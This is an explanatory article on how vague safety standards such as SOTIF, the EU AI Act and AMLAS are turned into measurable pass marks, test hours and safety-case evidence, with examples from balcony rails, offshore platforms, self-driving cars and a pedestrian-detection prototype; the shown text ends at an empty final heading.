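# How abstract AI safety standards are turned into concrete evidence requirements

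## What lies between a safety standard and the evidence that it has been met?

A safety standard is a published text stating what a product must achieve, or what its maker must do, for the product to count as safe. Legislators write some standards into law, and experts from industry and government agree on others in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Standards for artificial intelligence often state only a general aim. SOTIF, an ISO standard for automated driving, requires the absence of "unreasonable risk". The EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves the developers of the most capable models to define the levels of risk at which they will act. None of the three sets a pass mark, so somebody has to choose one before a developer can show that a system complies. The interpretive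 gap is the distance between a standard's wording and the tests, measures and pass marks needed to show that a product meets it.

### Three ways to write one requirement

The evidence needed to show that a safety standard has been met depends on whether the standard is prescriptive, goal-based or process-based. A prescriptive rule states the exact feature, test or value required, such as a balcony rail 1.1 metres high, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. A goal-based standard states an outcome, such as a rail that prevents falls, and leaves the means and the proof to the builder. To check it, the inspector has to decide how high is high enough, and for whom. A process standard lists activities to carry out and document, such as assessing and controlling the risk of falls, but doesn't specify a result. The inspector can read the documents, but the owner could meet the standard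 with a thorough assessment that leads to a low rail or a locked balcony door.

Scholars of regulation make similar distinctions under other names. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work that the regulator intervenes in. Technology-based rules govern what the firm does, performance-based rules govern its outputs, and management-based rules govern how it plans. Food safety is one of their examples of management-based rules. Regulations that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996 require meat and poultry plants to find the points in their process where they can control a hazard, set their own limit for each point, monitor it, and plan what to do when a reading passes the limit. A process standard can therefore produce a complete set of numerical limits that were all chosen by the firm that has to meet them.

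The three kinds are hard to separate in practice. In a 1988 case against General Motors, which the Mercatus Center quotes, an American court observed that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark differs little from requiring the vehicle to have lights. Most codes also layer all three kinds. New Zealand's building code opens with a goal, to "safeguard people from injury caused by falling", and then requires barriers "of appropriate height". One level down, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *Acceptable Solutions and Verification Methods For New Zealand Building Code Clause F4* (2017) gives the heights: 1,100 mm in most buildings, 1,000 mm on the balconies of homes, 900 mm on stairs and 800 mm in front of fixed seats, as in a theatre. England's legal requirement, under the heading *Protection from falling, collision and impact*, calls for barriers "where it is necessary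 to protect people" but sets no height, which official guidance supplies.

### From a goal to a pass mark

Turning "prevents falls" into "1.1 metres" takes seven decisions. They concern the hazard, the acceptance criterion (the level of risk or performance at which the product becomes acceptable), the quantity to measure, the threshold on that quantity, the test conditions, the sample size with the confidence it gives, and the decision rule for acting on the result. *A study of the effectiveness of guarding to prevent falls* (2025), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, traces the reasoning for guards at upper-floor windows, where English guidance gives two conflicting heights, 1,100 mm and 800 mm.

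The taller guard is meant to stop adults from tipping over it, and the lower one to deter children from climbing. Children use their elbows to climb, and their average elbow height is below 800 mm up to the age of eight, so a sill above that level is harder for them to get onto. An average two-year-old can already see over it, so children have less reason to climb.

For tipping, the next choice is whom to protect. The taller guard's height is based on a man taller than 99 percent of British men. A person can pivot over a rail that is lower than their centre of mass, so the relevant measurement is the height of this man's centre of mass. That height is 1,093 mm, which is rounded up to give the threshold of 1,100 mm. Protecting only the average man would give a lower threshold. According to the researchers' comparison of body sizes, an 800 mm guard protects less than 1 percent of British adults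 from tipping.

All this holds for a man who stands upright and still, in typical shoes, with his arms at his sides. The calculation ignores momentum, balance and the ability to recover from a stumble. Even measuring with a tape requires instructions. In New Zealand, builders measure from the finished floor and ignore the carpet, and on stairs they measure from the line that joins the front edges of the steps.

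Checking height takes one measurement per rail. Strength is harder to check because the test can destroy the rail, so the builder has to test a sample and infer the quality of the rest. Suppose 59 randomly chosen rails all hold. If one rail in twenty were bad, this would happen less than 5 percent of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048), so the builder can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in twenty would fail. Claiming fewer than one in a hundred with the same confidence takes 299 passes. The New Zealand code requires "adequate strength", which doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or a confidence level. The builder also needs a rule for what to do if a rail in the sample breaks. The options include scrapping the batch, testing a further sample, or fixing the weld and starting again, and each lets a different number of bad rails through.

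An evidence requirement combines these choices into one statement of what the developer must show, by which test or document, and with what result. When a rule specifies 1.1 metres for a rail, its writer has made the choices for every builder. When a standard sets only a goal, each builder makes them. A process standard also requires each builder to record the choices, and two builders can record quite different ones. For a program that screens job applications, even the quantity to measure is in dispute, because unfair rejection has no counterpart to the height of a centre of mass.

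### Proof and presumption

When a standard states only a goal, the developer usually has to argue that the system meets it, and a safety case is that argument in written form. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the established definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for the balcony would start with the claim that nobody is likely to fall, break that claim down by hazard, and attach measurements and load tests to each part. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have since included safety cases in their own policies. Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases start only at release. In older industries, engineers build the case from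 the first design onwards and maintain it until the system is retired. A case put together only at the end can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a file that confirms a decision somebody has already made.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for checking that a product meets the legal requirements. Depending on the product, the assessor is either an outside body or the provider, which is the AI Act's term for whoever develops a system and places it on the market. A numerical requirement is easy to check, but when the law requires something to be "appropriate", the assessor needs a number from elsewhere. In the EU, that number can come from a harmonised standard. The European Commission requests the standard from the European standards bodies, reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows the cited standard then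 has a presumption of conformity, which means that it counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities "to disprove conformity".

New Zealand's table of barrier heights works in a similar way. A builder who follows it counts as complying with the code. Builders may use another design, but they then have to show compliance some other way. Such arrangements give a voluntary document much of the force of a rule, but their value depends entirely on what the document contains. If a harmonised standard only required the provider to choose a measure of accuracy and write down the reasons, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity by doing so, and the interpretive gap would be as wide as before.

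### Why regulators leave the choices open

Britain debated this question at length before anyone applied it to AI. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens concluded that the country had too much workplace safety law and that much of it was irrelevant. Allison (1995), in *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation*, cites one of the committee's figures: of 270 accidents on construction sites in 1966, only 19 percent could be attributed to breaches of the law. Robens wanted industry to manage its own risks. The law moved that way onshore, but offshore oil kept its detailed regulations.

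On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. Government inspectors had visited the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called the inspections "superficial to the point of being little use". Vielvoye (1990) reports in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that Cullen also criticised the regulations for imposing solutions instead of setting objectives, falling behind the technology, and encouraging companies to put compliance ahead of safety. Cullen proposed that every operator submit a safety case for the regulator to accept, and that new regulations mainly set goals. The government agreed when it published his report on 12 November 1990, but expected that some detailed prescription would still be necessary (Hansard, 1990).

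Regulations followed in 1992, and after 30 November 1995 nobody could lawfully run an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case. The operator had to show that it had cut the risk of major accidents to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". Barrell, then head of offshore safety at the Health and Safety Executive, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that this meant weighing the risk against the time, trouble and cost of avoiding it, with the burden of proof on the operator. Barrell also said that not everything was now negotiable and that some minimum standards would remain. Allison, who later held the same post, said that inspectors had moved from something close to a tick-list to "difficult professional judgements" about whether a company's case was sound.

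The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, at a cost to industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. This is weaker evidence that the regulations worked than it seems, because the risk figures came from a limited number of the safety cases themselves, and only nine of the 21 companies surveyed acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others credited Cullen's report. Managers most often worried about a gradual return to prescriptive rules. Charles Woolfson, a critic of the industry, had the opposite concern, that companies were dismissing any specific target as "old-fashioned" and using the language of goal-setting to win themselves a free hand.

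*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) makes the fullest case for open standards for AI. It argues that to prescribe a design or a test, regulators need a fairly stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes, and that AI meets neither condition. AI is used for tasks as different as recommending films and detecting skin cancer, and developers keep changing their systems, which they understand better than regulators do. A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it addresses. If a regulator bans race as an input, for example, a model may still learn to discriminate from postcodes. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) adds that regulators would struggle to monitor and enforce performance standards for systems with many uses. Coglianese and Crum would therefore have the law require planning, testing, documentation and audit, but let developers decide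 what each involves. They accept more specific rules in some cases. An AI-assisted brake can take the same test as any other brake, and a regulator might reasonably dictate how a chatbot responds to a request for help with self-harm.

They point to other fields where this kind of regulation has reduced harm, including toxic air pollution and food poisoning. In both, the harm could be counted afterwards. But Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules especially where firms differ widely and their outputs are hard to monitor. Under those conditions, a regulator will also find it hard to tell whether a firm's plan has worked. Coglianese and Lazer also note how ambiguous "good management" is.

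Open wording also causes problems for the people who have to follow it. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) examines British financial regulation, which had moved towards broad principles shortly before the banking crisis. Supporters expected flexibility and less box-ticking, while critics expected uncertainty and firms that did the minimum. Black argues that both can be right at once, in different parts of the same regime. One paradox is that firms that are free to innovate may behave cautiously because they cannot tell what an enforcer will accept. Black concludes that principles need to be supplemented by detailed rules in some areas, and that principles are needed to stop firms from exploiting gaps in detailed rules. The British financial regulator kept a rulebook of several thousand pages even after its turn to principles.

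### Two kinds of openness

A regulator may leave a choice open because the right answer depends on the case. Cullen's inquiry recommended that platforms have a refuge where the crew could shelter during an emergency, but its analysis mainly concerned large platforms like Piper Alpha. When companies complained that a refuge was a poor fit for small or normally unmanned installations, Barrell replied that each operator should work out what its own installation needed and show that what it provided was adequate. Someone who knows the installation and its hazards can do that, and a competent inspector can follow the reasoning.

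A choice can also stay open because nobody knows the answer, or because people who know the same facts disagree. The height of a window guard is partly such a choice. The Health and Safety Executive researchers searched the literature from 1990 to 2023 and found no study that compared falls at different guard heights; earlier work had only compared a guard with no guard. Mechanics and body measurements provide a good argument for the 1,100 mm figure, but no accident record shows how many falls the extra 300 mm prevents. Some of those who want the lower guard object to how the taller one makes a building look, and no accident record could settle how much safety to trade for appearance. Leaving the height to each builder would not produce the missing study or end the disagreement.

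The word "appropriate" covers both situations, so a developer can seldom tell from the text of a standard which one applies. If facts about the particular product and its use would settle the choice, the developer is probably the right person to decide, and an inspector can ask for the reasons. If settling it would take research that nobody has done, or an agreement that nobody has reached, the developer is guessing, as anyone else would be. Coglianese and Crum argue that management duties can push AI firms to define what is still ill-defined. Such duties probably can, but a firm can define a threshold precisely and still have no evidence that it is the right one.

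## How does "no unreasonable risk" become a number of test hours for a self-driving car?

A self-driving car can injure someone while every part of it works as designed, because its designers failed to foresee a situation or its sensors can't detect enough to handle one. ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality* (SOTIF), covers such accidents. Work on it began in 2016, and ISO published the final version in June 2022. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a short circuit or a software crash, but not these accidents.

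*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes a lorry with plates of ice on its roof. The car behind can barely detect the ice, so it keeps its usual distance, and the ice slides off and hits it. A car that detects the falling ice may swerve, as its designers intended, and collide with a vehicle in the next lane. Engineers call the car's weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it, here the ice, a triggering condition.

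SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. Following a lorry on a dry road is probably known and safe. The icy lorry is unknown and unsafe until an engineer thinks of it, and known and unsafe after that. The fourth area, unknown and safe, holds situations that the car would handle well but nobody has checked. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim as shrinking the two unsafe areas until the remaining risk is acceptable.

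*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes, clause by clause, the loop a developer follows. The developer specifies the system, identifies behaviour that could cause harm, decides how much risk may remain, and searches for triggering conditions. If the risk looks too high, it changes the design, perhaps with a better sensor or a ban on driving in snow, and starts again. Otherwise it tests the car in the known scenarios and then searches for unknown ones, mostly by driving on real roads. Each one it finds becomes a known scenario that engineers can fix. The developer continues monitoring after release.

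Engineers can list the known unsafe scenarios and work through them, but they can only estimate the danger left from unknown ones by measuring how often the car still gets into dangerous situations in testing. That is why applying a standard about design involves deciding how many hours to test.

### Two blanks for the developer to fill

SOTIF relies mainly on two terms. An acceptance criterion is a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". A validation target is a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". A developer might choose one death in 100 million hours as its criterion, and 300 million hours of driving without a death as its target. The standard contains worked examples of such figures but doesn't prescribe values for either the criterion or the target. Betschinske and colleagues note that any safety factor must be at least 1, so the developer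 can't make the criterion laxer than its own benchmark. They also note that the standard sets no level of statistical confidence.

The SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) standard may not require a number. Burton (2022) says in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that the standard requires quantitative criteria, but Putze and colleagues went through the text clause by clause and found few mandatory statements and none that obliges a developer to quantify risk. Their reading is better supported, and it means that a developer could write its criteria in words. They also found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and SOTIF depend on that term. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) adds that the standard does not define the "performance targets"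 it uses for parts of a system. A later document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers the safety of the machine-learning parts.

These blanks have legal consequences. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. According to Putze and colleagues, German rules on autonomous vehicles go further and accept compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

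### Four ways to choose the tolerated risk

ISO 21448 lists four principles that can justify an acceptance criterion, and permits others. The examples below show how much the resulting criteria can differ. They take the risk of ordinary driving to be one death per 10 million hours, an indicative figure that *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) bases on accident data for European buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The other figures are illustrative unless a source is given.

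GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", compares the new system with an existing one. The criterion is one death per 10 million hours if the existing system is road traffic as a whole, or one per 40 million hours if it is a city bus service with a quarter of that death rate. Because the comparison is overall, a new system may have more accidents of one type if it has fewer of another.

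Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) bases its limit on the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die, older children and young teenagers, rather than on traffic deaths. European railway engineers, who have long used the principle, put this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year and allow one technical system to add at most a twentieth of it, or 1 in 100,000 a year. That limit equals one death per 50 million hours for a passenger who rides 500 hours a year, and one per 5 million for a passenger who rides 50. The limit can therefore be five times stricter than the death rate for ordinary driving or twice as lax, depending on how many hours the developer expects people to ride.

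ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is the test that Britain applied to offshore platforms. To get a number from it, engineers must first list the further safety measures available and what they cost. Suppose an extra sensor would halve the death rate from one in 10 million hours to one in 20 million, and that a car runs for 40,000 hours in its life. The sensor would prevent 0.002 deaths per car. If society values preventing a death at €3 million, this reduction is worth €6,000 per car. If the sensor costs €2,000, it should go on the car, and the tolerated rate halves. If it costs €100,000, the developer can argue that the cost is out of proportion and keep the old rate. The tolerated rate will therefore fall as sensors get cheaper, even if the standard doesn't change.

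A positive risk balance requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes. The standard's own example is automatic emergency braking, where the car could brake for nothing and be hit from behind. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a case of risk balance, in which the car may brake for nothing no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. To get a figure, the developer divides the distance all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year. With 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, the car may make one such error every 2 million kilometres. This limit is strict because most needless braking doesn't end in a collision, but it is also generous because it assumes the system will prevent every rear-end collision that humans cause. The developer can adjust for both, but has to estimate the system's benefit before it has been on the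 market long enough to measure it.

Developers can also combine the principles. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) requires both that the remaining risk be no greater than with a competent human driver and that the benefits outweigh any new risks. It then divides the overall criterion into separate targets for each class of scenario. An average can still hide a danger to one group, such as cyclists, but the standard requires the developer to show, before full testing, that no known scenario could lead to unreasonable risk for specific road users. The developer again decides what counts as unreasonable for a cyclist.

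### From a rate to test hours

Once the developer has a tolerated rate of λ (lambda) harmful events per hour, it can calculate how long the car must drive without one. If events happen independently and at this constant rate, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This is the Poisson model, which the standard's example also uses.

The developer wants to avoid passing a bad car by luck. A car whose true rate is exactly λ should therefore have only a small chance, α (alpha), of completing the test with a clean record. Setting e^(−λT) equal to α and solving for T gives:

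T = −ln(α) / λ

The confidence level is 1 − α, so −ln(α) is about 1.2 at 70 percent confidence (α = 0.3) and about 3.0 at 95 percent (α = 0.05). The logic is the same as in testing 59 balcony rails and finding that none breaks.

| Tolerated rate | Test hours at 70% confidence | Test hours at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 event in 10 million hours | 12 million | 30 million |
| 1 event in 100 million hours | 120 million | 300 million |

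A developer in the top left corner needs 12 million hours, and one in the bottom right needs 300 million, about 25 times as many, though both could cite the same sentence of ISO 21448. A thousand cars driving day and night would finish the shorter test in 16 months and the longer one in 34 years. Most of the difference comes from the tolerated rate, but the confidence level alone accounts for a factor of 2.5. The standard's example uses 67 percent confidence, at which a car exactly at the tolerated limit has a one-in-three chance of passing. Raising the confidence to 99 percent would take about four times the distance.

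Cars that are safer than required can also fail the test. A car twice as safe as the criterion requires would fail the 95 percent test 78 percent of the time, because it would probably have at least one event in so many hours. A car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. The developer can decide in advance to accept one event, but this lengthens the test from 300 million hours to 474 million. The developer can't wait until an event happens and then extend the test. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this gives a substandard car extra chances to pass, so the stated confidence no longer holds. Under this method, a failed test has to start over.

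The required number of test hours also depends on the statistical method. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts with an assumption about which rates are plausible, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. A flat prior, which favours no rate over another, leads to the formula above. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to rates near zero. It reduces the requirement from 300 million hours to 192 million without any new evidence about the car. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until experts agree on a method for including earlier knowledge.

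*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this arithmetic famous. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years of non-stop driving at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars were 20 percent better than human drivers would take billions of miles.

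A large operator can now drive such distances. By mid-2025 Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. But the formula assumes that the car stays the same throughout, while Waymo was updating its software and moving into new cities. It also assumes that test driving resembles later use, so hours on dry roads in Arizona are weak evidence of how safely the car will drive in snow.

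### How developers avoid driving that far

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving and concluded that none can fully replace it. A unit of the car-parts maker Continental funded the research and employed two of the six authors. It would presumably welcome shorter tests, so the conclusion doesn't seem to be biased in its favor. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings of each method are their own judgement.

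Testers can count an event that happens more often than deaths, such as needless braking. It leads to the harm in the criterion only if someone is close behind, fails to react in time, and is seriously injured. Suppose each of these steps has a probability of one in ten. One serious injury in 100 million hours then corresponds to one needless braking in 100,000 hours, which shortens the test from 300 million hours to 300,000.

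The thousandfold saving depends on three probabilities that the road test doesn't measure. If each is two in ten rather than the assumed one in ten, the true risk is eight times the tolerated one. The example in the standard treats these probabilities as known from field data. Putze and colleagues object that they can depend on the car. A car that uses motorways more, for instance, will spend more time behind lorries and so meet more falling ice. They also point out that the example considers one dangerous behaviour at a time, although several can lead to the same injury and their risks add up.

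Engineers can also use data from near misses. They record how close the car came to a collision in each encounter, for instance by how many seconds remained before impact, then fit a curve to the most extreme cases and extend it to the point of contact. Studies by Åsljung and colleagues, which the review covers, produced collision estimates consistent with accident statistics from far less driving than the formula requires. However, the estimates varied a great deal with the measure of closeness, and the method assumes that collisions are a more extreme version of near misses. This is plausible when a car brakes slightly late, but if a car doesn't see a pedestrian at all, its earlier records may contain no sign of the problem.

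Simulation allows many more test hours for the same money. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two approaches. In the first, engineers vary the speeds, distances and weather in a set of scenarios, simulate the car's response, and weight each result by how often the scenario occurs in traffic. In the second, they replay complete recordings of real trips with the current software and estimate how many collisions the car would have had. The first approach depends on having the right scenarios and weights, and on simulated sensors that make the same mistakes as real ones. Replaying recordings involves less guesswork about traffic, but the other drivers in a recording can't react to what the current software does. Moving a camera on the car can also make old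 recordings unrepresentative, because the car would now see the same street differently.

The guidance describes a third approach, which still uses real roads but tests independent parts of the car separately. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million encounters. Engineers can then test each sensor against the one-in-10,000 figure, which is much easier to demonstrate. But fog can blind both sensors at once, in which case the calculation greatly underestimates the risk. The developer therefore first needs evidence that the errors are independent, which is itself hard to collect for rare conditions.

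Many researchers expect testing by scenario to become the main method. The developer builds a catalogue of situations and tests the car in each, on a track or in a simulator. To replace road hours, the catalogue has to cover enough of what the car will meet, but Betschinske and colleagues found no figure in the literature for how much coverage is enough. Testers also can test only some speeds and distances, and they have to assume that the car behaves similarly in between. Research has shown that this doesn't always hold, so a car that stops for a pedestrian at 40 and at 50 km/h might not stop at 45. Burton adds that nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on real roads, so any failure rate measured on a chosen set of tests is only an approximation of the rate in use.

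The developer can also do less test driving. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, another document on automated driving, suggests that level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over, need about as much road testing as current level 2 systems, which a human supervises constantly. Betschinske and colleagues observe that the calculation used for level 2 would give an infeasible distance at higher levels. The draft's suggestion may be sensible if simulation and track tests make up the difference, but the amount of driving is then based on what the industry already does rather than on the risk the developer has called acceptable.

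### What regulators have fixed

The EU has done the most to put numbers into law. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles defines unreasonable risk as risk that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations, which amounts to choosing GAMAB over the other three principles. The manufacturer must still define the acceptance criteria and derive the validation targets. The figure of one death per 10 million hours appears only in a footnote, which says it "could be considered". A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is as safe.

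Ciuffo and colleagues confirm that the regulation sets no specific criterion, measure or method, and that even a qualitative criterion is allowed. In non-binding guidance, they suggest comparing a robotaxi with a taxi, a shuttle with a bus, and automated valet parking with ordinary parking. Where comparable data don't exist, the manufacturer may propose expert judgement. They also recommend caution with the footnote's figure, since an average across all European vehicles fits no particular service. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) had raised a similar concern about the draft. It wanted criteria based on recent data for the area and service in question, because old national averages could make parking less safe.

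The footnote doesn't give a confidence level either. Demonstrating its figure with 95 percent confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. The regulation originally applied only to small series, which a UK Government memorandum puts at no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove ten hours a day, they would take about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. Until then, a manufacturer limited to a small series would have had to support the footnote's figure with simulation and other indirect evidence. An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), has since lifted the limit for automated valet parking, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports.

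The same regulation is far more exact about individual manoeuvres. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, or a cyclist at up to 15 km/h. If the pedestrian or cyclist is hidden from view, the car must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The car must also avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in, if it is closing on that vehicle at 60 km/h and at least 1.64 seconds remain before impact. That figure is based on a tenth of a second to start braking, three tenths to reach full braking, and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. Manufacturers can depart from the listed parameters if they document their reasons and show that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk. An inspector can check a braking test in an afternoon, but the manufacturer must still define and defend the overall death rate, which includes scenarios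 that nobody listed.

The United Nations adopted its own rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a parallel global technical regulation. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that they take effect in January 2027 and include duties to test the system, submit safety management to audit, monitor vehicles in use and record data, all to ensure the absence of unreasonable risk. None of these reports mentions a tolerated accident rate.

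China helped draft the global technical regulation and plans to set more specific technical requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems in mandatory national standards, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). A German-language report by 王 (2026), *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, adds that the text was complete and awaiting approval in June and includes standardised test scenarios. Every manufacturer would then face some of the same tests, whatever overall criterion it had chosen.

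UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists the topics that a developer's safety case must address. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) notes that UL 4600 contains no performance or pass/fail criteria. An assessor can check whether a developer has left a topic out, but two developers can cover every topic and still disagree about how many test hours are enough.

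Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher bar than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Accident statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest, so somebody has to estimate their death rate. Suppose careful drivers account for 80 percent of driving hours and 20 percent of deaths. Their death rate is then a quarter of the average, or one in 40 million hours if the European figure applies. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car meets that rate takes 120 million test hours. If careful drivers account for 40 percent of deaths instead, 60 million hours are enough.

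## How does a machine-learning component get its pass mark?

A tolerated accident rate applies to the whole car, but developers test the part that recognises pedestrians on images, so they need a pass mark for images, such as the share of pedestrians it must find. This part is usually a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples instead of following programmed rules. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method from the University of York for building a safety case around such a component.

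### What AMLAS requires

AMLAS has six stages, which developers repeat as problems come to light.

| Stage | What the developer does | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet | List of those requirements |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translates them into properties that a test can measure | Measurable requirements, with a check that they fit the original ones |
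| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Data requirements, three data sets, a log of how they were made |
| 4. Learning | Trains several models and selects one | The model, a development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data its developers haven't seen | Verification results and log |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model and tests the whole system | Log of expected errors, integration test results |

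Each stage ends with a written argument. Counting inputs and templates, AMLAS lists 34 items that a complete safety case contains.

Developers draw the arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, explains the notation. A GSN diagram starts with a claim, called a goal. Strategies break the goal into smaller goals until each one is supported by a piece of evidence, called a solution. Other boxes record the context, assumptions and justifications. AMLAS provides a pattern for each stage, which is a diagram with blanks in curly brackets. One goal in the verification pattern is that "{ML safety requirement}" is satisfied on the test data. The developer fills in the requirement and attaches the results. The diagram has the same structure whether the requirement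 is to find 93 percent of pedestrians or 99.9 percent.

The requirements must cover both performance and robustness, where robustness means that the model still works on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, such as flooded roads. The developer must verify every requirement at least once. The people who train the model must not see the verification data, because they might fix the model's errors on those particular images and leave the general weakness in place.

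AMLAS sets no binding number. It takes the acceptable level of risk from the wider safety process, and the argument includes the assumption that this process got the component's requirements right. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing risk criteria on an existing system, an existing standard, or the views of experts and users, which may come from personal experience. Figures such as 93 percent accuracy appear only in illustrative examples.

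Hawkins and colleagues also warn that a model's test results don't generally measure risk. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading it as 70, but a simple accuracy score counts the two errors equally. The score also depends on how the data was labelled. In an eye-scan study they cite, the same model made 30 percent fewer errors when three specialists settled the correct labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

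### How "all" became 93 percent

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians, and publishes the whole safety case with its code and data. SMIRK is a research prototype that runs only in a simulator. The simulated car drives on a country road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar reports an object less than four seconds from impact, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects anything that doesn't resemble the training data, such as a traffic cone. If the object passes both networks and a final check for physical plausibility, the car brakes.

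The team first rated two hazards. It considered missing a pedestrian very severe but controllable, since the driver can still brake, and braking for nothing severe and very hard to control. Neither rating included how often the hazard would be tolerated. The system requirement is absolute. SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The next requirement is for the recognition component to identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" once the four-second limit is reached. One level further down, the component must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 percent accuracy.

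Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent threshold from an example in AMLAS rather than deriving it from the hazard analysis. They report that they validated it in a feasibility analysis and later in system tests. The other thresholds come from various sources.

| What the threshold governs | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Time to impact at which the camera check starts | 4 seconds | Earlier braking system, checked against braking distances |
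| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | AMLAS example |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | Modelled on earlier research |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | Modelled on earlier research |
| Position error | At most 50 cm | Adapted from an earlier pedestrian detector |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images a second | Going faster would barely shorten the braking distance |
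| Overlap between predicted and true outline that counts as a detection | At least 50% | Discussion within the team |
| Confidence needed to report a pedestrian | 0.448 | Tuned on development data to meet the 0.1% limit |
| Distance at which the anomaly detector works | At least 10 m | Set after it proved unreliable at closer range |

Only the four-second limit and the processing speed have a stated connection to how a car stops. The last two values depend on what the networks could do. The rest were borrowed so that other researchers could compare SMIRK with earlier work, but none of the values comes from a tolerated rate of injury.

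### The test set and the results

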